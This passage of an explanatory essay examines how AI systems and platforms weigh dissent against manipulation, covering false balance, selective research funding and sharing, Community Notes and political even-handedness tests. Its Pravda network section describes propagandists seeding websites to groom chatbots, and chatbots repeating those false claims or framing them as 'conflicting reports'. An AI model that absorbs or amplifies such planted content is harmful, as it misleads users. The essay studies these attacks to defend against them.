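*Habermolt* (2026), which describes a related system, reports that the machine did better than human mediators in a large British study. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), just over 56 per cent of participants preferred the machine's statements, a clear but modest lead. The same paper reports that the machine incorporated dissenting voices instead of appealing only to the majority.

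This doesn't show that dissenters changed the conclusion. The machine searches for statements that many people will endorse, so a minority's criticism should affect the result to the extent that including it gains endorsements without losing others. Suppose four people in a group trust the official inflation figure of 3 per cent, and a fifth has seen the online-shop data and thinks inflation was 5 per cent. All five could probably endorse the sentence "Official figures may not reflect everyone's experience of rising prices". That acknowledges the dissenter but omits the claim that the official figure is wrong, which somebody should check.

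*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reviews broader objections from critics. Volpe argues that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández points out that the choice of what to optimise, the training data and the method of combining opinions all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also argue that treating political conflict as a technical problem takes the politics out of it.

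The machine's defenders can reply that it was meant to find common ground, not to discover facts. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines common ground as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. The machine's statements are proposals, which participants can reject. Under this definition, people can endorse a statement without changing their beliefs, let alone making them more accurate.

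*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine gives participants no information and is designed on the assumption that they are already informed. If they all share a mistaken belief, nothing in the procedure will contradict it. Organisers could reduce this risk by giving participants evidence from outside the group before they write their opinions, and by publishing unresolved factual objections alongside the agreed statement.

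## How can a system tell a useful outsider from a manipulator?

Anyone who publishes unresolved factual objections will eventually publish one that somebody planted. Suppose the statistical office reports inflation of 3 per cent, but three web pages put it at 5. The online-shop group wrote one from its own price data, a blogger wrote another after misreading a chart, and an investment fund that will make money if people expect prices to rise wrote the third. A system can't tell the pages apart by how rare their claim is, because all three make the same one, and the fund's page probably looks the best. The pages differ in how each author arrived at the number, but the text may not show that.

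### What a second opinion does to a consensus

A cautious system might show both figures and let readers decide, but this risks false balance.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave 393 US residents a statement about economics, along with the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some participants also read a short comment from one economist on each side. The panel was close to unanimous on two of the four statements used in the study. For example, 93 per cent agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2 per cent disagreed. On these two statements, participants who read the comments perceived less agreement among the economists than those who saw only the percentages, and were less likely to think there was enough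 agreement to guide government policy. Where the economists were divided, the comments made little difference.

The effect was small, but everyone in the experiment could see the exact percentages, which chatbot users rarely can. However, Koehler measured what people thought about the experts, not whether those people changed their own minds.

Imundo and Rapp (2021) ran three experiments on beliefs about climate change. Contrarian statements lowered people's belief in it and their estimate of how much experts agree, even when the mainstream view appeared alongside. The contrarian's expertise made no difference. But these effects disappeared when participants then read a weight-of-evidence statement describing the broader consensus among experts. According to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021), the researchers see such statements as a way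 for journalists to include fringe voices without making a settled question look open.

This sounds more hopeful than Koehler's result but is compatible with it. Koehler compared percentages alone with percentages plus two comments, so the experiment shows that the comments weaken the message but doesn't show that the percentages are useless. An AI answer that includes a fringe view should therefore state the weight of evidence and shouldn't give the two sides equal space. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) describes two other options for public debates: inviting more defenders of the consensus than deniers, and warning the audience about false balance beforehand.

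Counting experts can overstate the evidence when they all rely on the same official price survey. It would be more accurate to say that most economists accept the survey and one separate set of price data disagrees with it.

### When does dissent do harm?

A system could also try to keep harmful dissent out, if it could recognise it. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, tried to say when dissent holds back knowledge instead of advancing it. They argue that dissent from a hypothesis is harmful in this sense if four conditions all hold:

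1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates the established standards of its field.
3. It protects producers from the risk of error at the public's expense.
4. The risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people.

One of their examples is research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Ninety per cent of the government-funded studies on low doses found a link with harm, while none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A resembles. This made harm harder to detect and broke the toxicology convention that test animals should respond to the kind of substance being tested.

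Bad research doesn't usually hold a field back, because other scientists can ignore it. Biddle and Leuschner point out that a badly argued attack on Einstein's account of simultaneity would have almost no effect on physics, since nobody powerful has a use for it. In climate science, however, two critics published flawed attacks on the "hockey stick" graph of past temperatures. Specialists quickly found the flaws, but in 2005 a US congressman still used the criticism to demand funding records, computer code and a detailed research history from Michael Mann, one of the graph's creators. Replying took time that Mann would have spent on research.

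Biddle and Leuschner deliberately leave out motives. Scientists who want money or fame often do good work, and motives are very hard to prove.

The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object that the four conditions miss some of the clearest cases. Miller explains in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* that people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or say that childhood vaccines are unsafe, work against the interests of drug companies. Their dissent therefore doesn't meet the third condition. De Melo-Martín and Intemann also observe that scientists often disagree about whether anyone has broken a standard, because one group discards as noise what another regards as a signal.

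Miller replies that a missed case doesn't refute Biddle and Leuschner, because they offered sufficient conditions, but accepts that missing it makes their account much less useful. Miller's own proposal is to condemn dissent that comes from a politically illegitimate process, spreads the risks of error unfairly, or uses standards of evidence that can't produce a meaningful result. In one experiment, nearly all the ladybirds that ate a genetically modified maize were dead after eight days. The company's researcher then ran another, stopped recording after seven days, and declared the maize safe for ladybirds.

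The standard-of-evidence test is the most practical of the three for an AI system, which can read a study's methods and check whether the study could have produced the opposite result. Fairness is harder to judge without first settling the dispute. For example, AIDS denialists believe that the treatment causes the symptoms, so each side thinks the other's policy puts patients at risk.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann doubt that any test will work. In their 2014 paper, *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?*, they rejected two popular tests, which require dissenters to respond to criticism and to share some of the field's standards. Their 2018 book, *The Fight against Doubt*, argues that every filter for bad dissent also risks removing good science, according to Furman's review of the same name. A ban on financial interests, for example, would exclude Paul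 Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety who has investments in the vaccine industry.

They would rather build justified trust between scientists and the public, so that bad dissent does less damage. Their main example is South Africa's president Thabo Mbeki, who suspected mainstream AIDS researchers of racism and turned to fringe scientists. Furman estimates there were 330,000 avoidable deaths. Trust probably would have prevented many of them, but it takes years to build, and search engines have to select which pages to show in the meantime.

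*On epistemically detrimental dissent* gives a simpler account, with two core causes of harm: skewed science and its effective spread to the public. An AI company has little influence over the science but a great deal over its spread. It can show a doubtful study and its criticisms to people who search for the study, without including it in every answer on the subject.

### Honest research, selectively funded

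These tests mostly check the dissenting research for problems, but a firm can mislead a whole field with honest research.

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe how industry funding shaped research on drugs for irregular heartbeats. Doctors believed that suppressing the irregular beats would prevent heart attacks. Cautious researchers at Harvard tested the drugs by counting deaths, which took years. Others measured only whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded researchers who already preferred the quick method. Those researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government panels, and their method became the norm. By the time a large trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds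 of thousands.

The companies hadn't needed to change anyone's mind. Holman and Bruner showed that selective funding is enough to mislead a research community by adapting Zollman's model of researchers choosing between two treatments. Each researcher has a method that makes a treatment look somewhat better or worse than it is. A firm funds anyone whose method makes its drug look better, and funded researchers run more trials. Researchers sometimes leave, and newcomers learn their methods from existing members, more often from those who run more trials, in proportion to the number they run. If two researchers would each run 75 trials a round and one gets funding for another 100, newcomers are more than twice as likely to learn from the funded one as from the other. Even modest funding made the simulated community much less likely to settle on the better treatment.

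Independent funding can make this worse, because a public agency that supports the most productive researchers will tend to pick those whom industry has already made productive.

### Honest research, selectively shared

A firm may not need to fund research to mislead people. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) modelled one of the tobacco industry's tactics, publicising independent studies that happened to suit it. They added officials and a propagandist to Zollman's model. The officials follow the research but do none themselves, and the propagandist sends them every genuine result that favours the worse treatment.

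In one setting, 20 scientists each treat ten patients a round. The new treatment works 55 per cent of the time and the old one 50 per cent. An official's belief shifts according to the number of successes minus the number of failures.

- An average study of the new treatment has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, so each scientist an official follows contributes +1 a round.
- By chance, about 26 per cent of the studies have more failures than successes. If all 20 scientists test the new treatment, that is about five studies a round.
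- These five have an average of three more failures than successes, so together they contribute about −16.

An official who follows ten scientists therefore gets +10 from them and −16 from the propagandist, so they grow more confident in the wrong answer every round. Only someone who follows more than about 16 of the 20 scientists will tend towards the right answer. The scientists themselves usually reach the right conclusion.

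Larger studies are a strong defence. If each scientist treats 100 patients, the propagandist's selection still adds up to about −16, but each scientist now contributes +10, so following two scientists is enough to outweigh it. Some of the propagandist's power comes from officials counting a study twice when they hear about it from both the scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the propagandist became weaker but could still mislead people.

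A firm that wants to mislead people with its own research should make its studies as small as possible. With 1,000 patients in one study, it would almost certainly find that the new treatment is better. If it treats each patient as a separate study, it can publish the 450 or so failures and withhold the rest.

The model also shows a drawback of transient diversity. A long disagreement can help scientists avoid settling on the wrong theory, but it also gives a propagandist more time and more stray results to use. When the problem was hard, officials in the model did better if the scientists agreed quickly.

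Weatherall and colleagues then replaced the propagandist with a well-meaning journalist who reports one result for each side every round. Officials still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random. Fair reporting never improved their beliefs. An AI answer that always cites one study for and one against would work the same way.

Weatherall and colleagues suggest detecting this kind of selection by comparing the pattern of a source's results with everyone else's. In the example above, about half of all ten-patient studies favour the new treatment, a quarter favour the old one and the rest are ties. A source that reports twenty results in a row against the new treatment is almost certainly leaving some out.

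An unusual pattern alone doesn't prove manipulation. The online-shop group's figures may be above the official ones every month because the official survey has a flaw. The group can answer the suspicion by publishing its method in advance and releasing every month's figure, including unfavorable ones. But these steps wouldn't expose the kind of selection Holman and Bruner describe, because the funded researchers may publish everything they find. To catch it, a system would have to compare what different studies measured, such as heartbeats in some and deaths in others.

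### The Pravda network

Propagandists have begun to write for AI systems as well as for people. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. The group called this tactic "LLM grooming". According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, came to the same view a month later.

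Nukta's *Russian disinformation 'infects' AI chatbots, researchers warn* reports that NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33 per cent of their answers, and seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles.

In April 2025 another group of researchers found far lower rates. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site.

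Much of the difference between the two results comes from the questions. NewsGuard put each claim in three ways, one of which imitated a person trying to produce propaganda. It published neither its full list of prompts nor its scoring rules. According to the later study, NewsGuard chose obscure claims, and its percentage included some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Only five of the later study's 13 prompts came from NewsGuard, and three were about well-known falsehoods that the press had already debunked. The later study also tested fewer chatbots, several weeks after NewsGuard's report, so companies had time to fix the published examples. Neither study sampled the questions people really ask, so neither percentage measures how likely an ordinary user is to encounter propaganda.

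The later study attributes the citations of Pravda sites to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. When a search finds only one account of an event, the chatbot uses that account. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, 14 were replies to NewsGuard's prompts and 20 to prompts about very specific stories, such as alleged biological laboratories in Armenia.

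Data voids and grooming can easily occur together, though the study presents them as alternatives. A propagandist trying to reach chatbots should choose subjects that nobody else covers, which would produce this pattern. Lawfare describes false stories that spread through fringe outlets until AI systems pick them up. The study also can't rule out influence through training data, which leaves no citation. Only four of the answers cited Pravda in support of a false claim, so in at least 17 of the 21 false answers, the chatbot got the claim from somewhere else or made it up.

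Most of the answers that cited Pravda without endorsing it warned readers about the claim. But in ten of them, about a third, the chatbot created false balance by presenting Pravda's propaganda as one side of "conflicting reports".

Later results are mixed. In August 2025 NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35 per cent of answers, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. These claims came from many sources besides Pravda. Over the same year the chatbots had stopped declining to answer, probably because more of them searched the web. In October the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine and found Russian state-attributed sources, a broader category than Pravda sites, in 18 per cent of answers. Some of its questions were deliberately slanted. In November the University of Technology Sydney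 published an informal check in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's original claims as false (UTS, 2025). These tests used different questions and definitions, so they don't show a trend.

Because the network's sites copy their material, a program that merges copies before counting would treat 150 websites as a handful of sources. This wouldn't help in a data void, where one false account is still the only one available. There, the best answer is to say that only one unconfirmed source makes the claim, and to name who runs it. That answer would also be fair to an honest outsider who is the first to report something.

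### Agreement across a divide

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, assesses claims by who agrees with them rather than by their source. Volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. Under this approach, called bridging, X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

The program learns from past ratings which people tend to agree. It then explains each rating, on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), as a sum:

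rating ≈ baseline + general helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The baseline accounts for how generous raters are. The program works out viewpoints from the ratings, as positive or negative numbers, without asking anyone about their politics. When a rater's number and a note's number have the same sign, their product is positive and raises the expected rating. The program decides whether to display a note using only the general helpfulness term, which has to reach 0.40 in the basic version.

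Suppose the baseline is 0.20, and raters have a viewpoint of either −1 or +1. Two notes get these average ratings:

| | Raters at −1 | Raters at +1 | General helpfulness | Note's viewpoint | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | −0.05 | Yes |
| Note B | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | −0.45 | No |

For Note B, raters at −1 give 0.20 + 0.35 + 0.45 = 1.00, and raters at +1 give 0.20 + 0.35 − 0.45 = 0.10. If 90 of its 100 raters are at −1, its average rating is 0.91, well above anything Note A could get, but its general helpfulness is still 0.35, so X doesn't show the note. A crowd from one side therefore can't get its own note shown by rating it highly. The real program also penalises large values, especially of general helpfulness, so it attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can.

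This is a good defence against a manipulator with many supporters on one side, but the calculation doesn't take into account whether a note is true. Note B might say that online prices rose by 5 per cent and link to the full data, but it stays hidden if the government's supporters reject it because it embarrasses the government. A note that repeats a mistake both sides share can also pass easily.

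The notes that do appear are mostly accurate. A 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA* checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5 per cent of them entirely accurate. A 2025 study in *PNAS* found that once a post had a note, people reposted it about 46 per cent less than they otherwise would have. But notes often arrive after most of the reposting has happened, so the reduction over a post's whole life was only about 12 per cent.

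The larger problem is useful notes that never appear. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found that X had left unpublished more than 90 per cent of the notes people submitted up to March 2025. Many of these were poor or got too few ratings, so the figure doesn't show how many useful notes were missed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, provides a better indication. It examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US elections for which volunteers had written accurate notes, and found that X wasn't showing a note to all users on 74 per cent of them.

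In July 2025 X began a trial that lets AI programs write Community Notes, while people still rate them. This could speed up the process and cover posts that no volunteer gets to. It could also give raters more notes than they can check, and a program that learns from the ratings may get better at sounding acceptable to both sides without getting any more accurate. A true note will still fail if one side rejects it, whether a person or a program wrote it.

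### Who decides?

A system could use Wikipedia's due weight rule or bridging to decide which outside views to admit. It could also judge sources by their track record, or its developer could test whether its answers treat opposing sides alike.

| Rule | What earns a place | Who decides | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due weight | Prominence in reliable sources | Editors and publishers | Errors that those sources share |
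| Bridging | Approval from people who usually disagree | Raters, and the company that sets the threshold | Truths that one side rejects |
| Track record | Earlier claims that turned out right | Whoever settles what happened | Newcomers, and claims nobody can test |
| Even-handedness test | Similar treatment of opposing requests | The developer | Views that belong to neither side |

A track record is the only one of these that depends directly on being right. A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the online-shop group gives an 80 per cent chance that the statistical office will revise its inflation figure upwards, and a bank gives 20 per cent. If it does, the group scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, which is better than the bank's 0.64 because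 lower scores are better. Over many such forecasts, a lucky guesser will usually score worse than someone with relevant knowledge.

But in this example the statistical office settles the outcome. If it refuses to admit a mistake, the group's record will suffer even though the group was right. It helps to test the outsider's method where nobody disputes the answer. The economist Alberto Cavallo did this with prices from supermarket websites in five Latin American countries. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, his figures were close to official inflation. In Argentina they were nearly three times the official rate. The agreement elsewhere suggested that the error was much more likely to be in the Argentine government's figures than in his method. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over the quality of its data.

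Developers' even-handedness tests have a narrower purpose. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as requests to argue for the Democrats' and the Republicans' approaches to health care. Another model judged whether the tested model answered both requests equally thoroughly and willingly. Claude Opus 4.1 passed on 95 per cent of the pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 97 and GPT-5 on 89. A month earlier, OpenAI had described its own test, with about 500 prompts on 100 topics.

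Such tests can catch a chatbot that writes a good essay for one party and a weak one for the other. They don't check for views that neither party holds, so a model could score perfectly without ever mentioning the online-shop data. They also make equal treatment the goal, which is reasonable for a choice between two health policies but would create false balance on whether vaccines cause autism. The developer chooses the pairs, the judge and the pass mark. A July 2025 executive order required US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, which gives officials some say in what neutral means.

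Manipulators will try to game whichever rule a system uses. They can found a respectable-looking journal to make a view seem better supported, or recruit raters who pretend to hold opposing views. A long public record of correct predictions is harder to fake, but it takes years to build, and an outsider with an urgent warning may not have one. Systems could therefore set lower requirements where less is at stake. An identifiable author might be enough for a page to appear in search results. The page might need checkable evidence before an answer includes its claim as a minority view, and independent confirmation before an answer states the claim as fact.

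Outsiders also need a way to find out when a system has rejected their work. X publishes the code and ratings behind Community Notes, which let researchers count the accurate notes that X wasn't showing. When a chatbot's search filter drops a page, the author usually gets no notice, and nobody outside the company can look up the reason.
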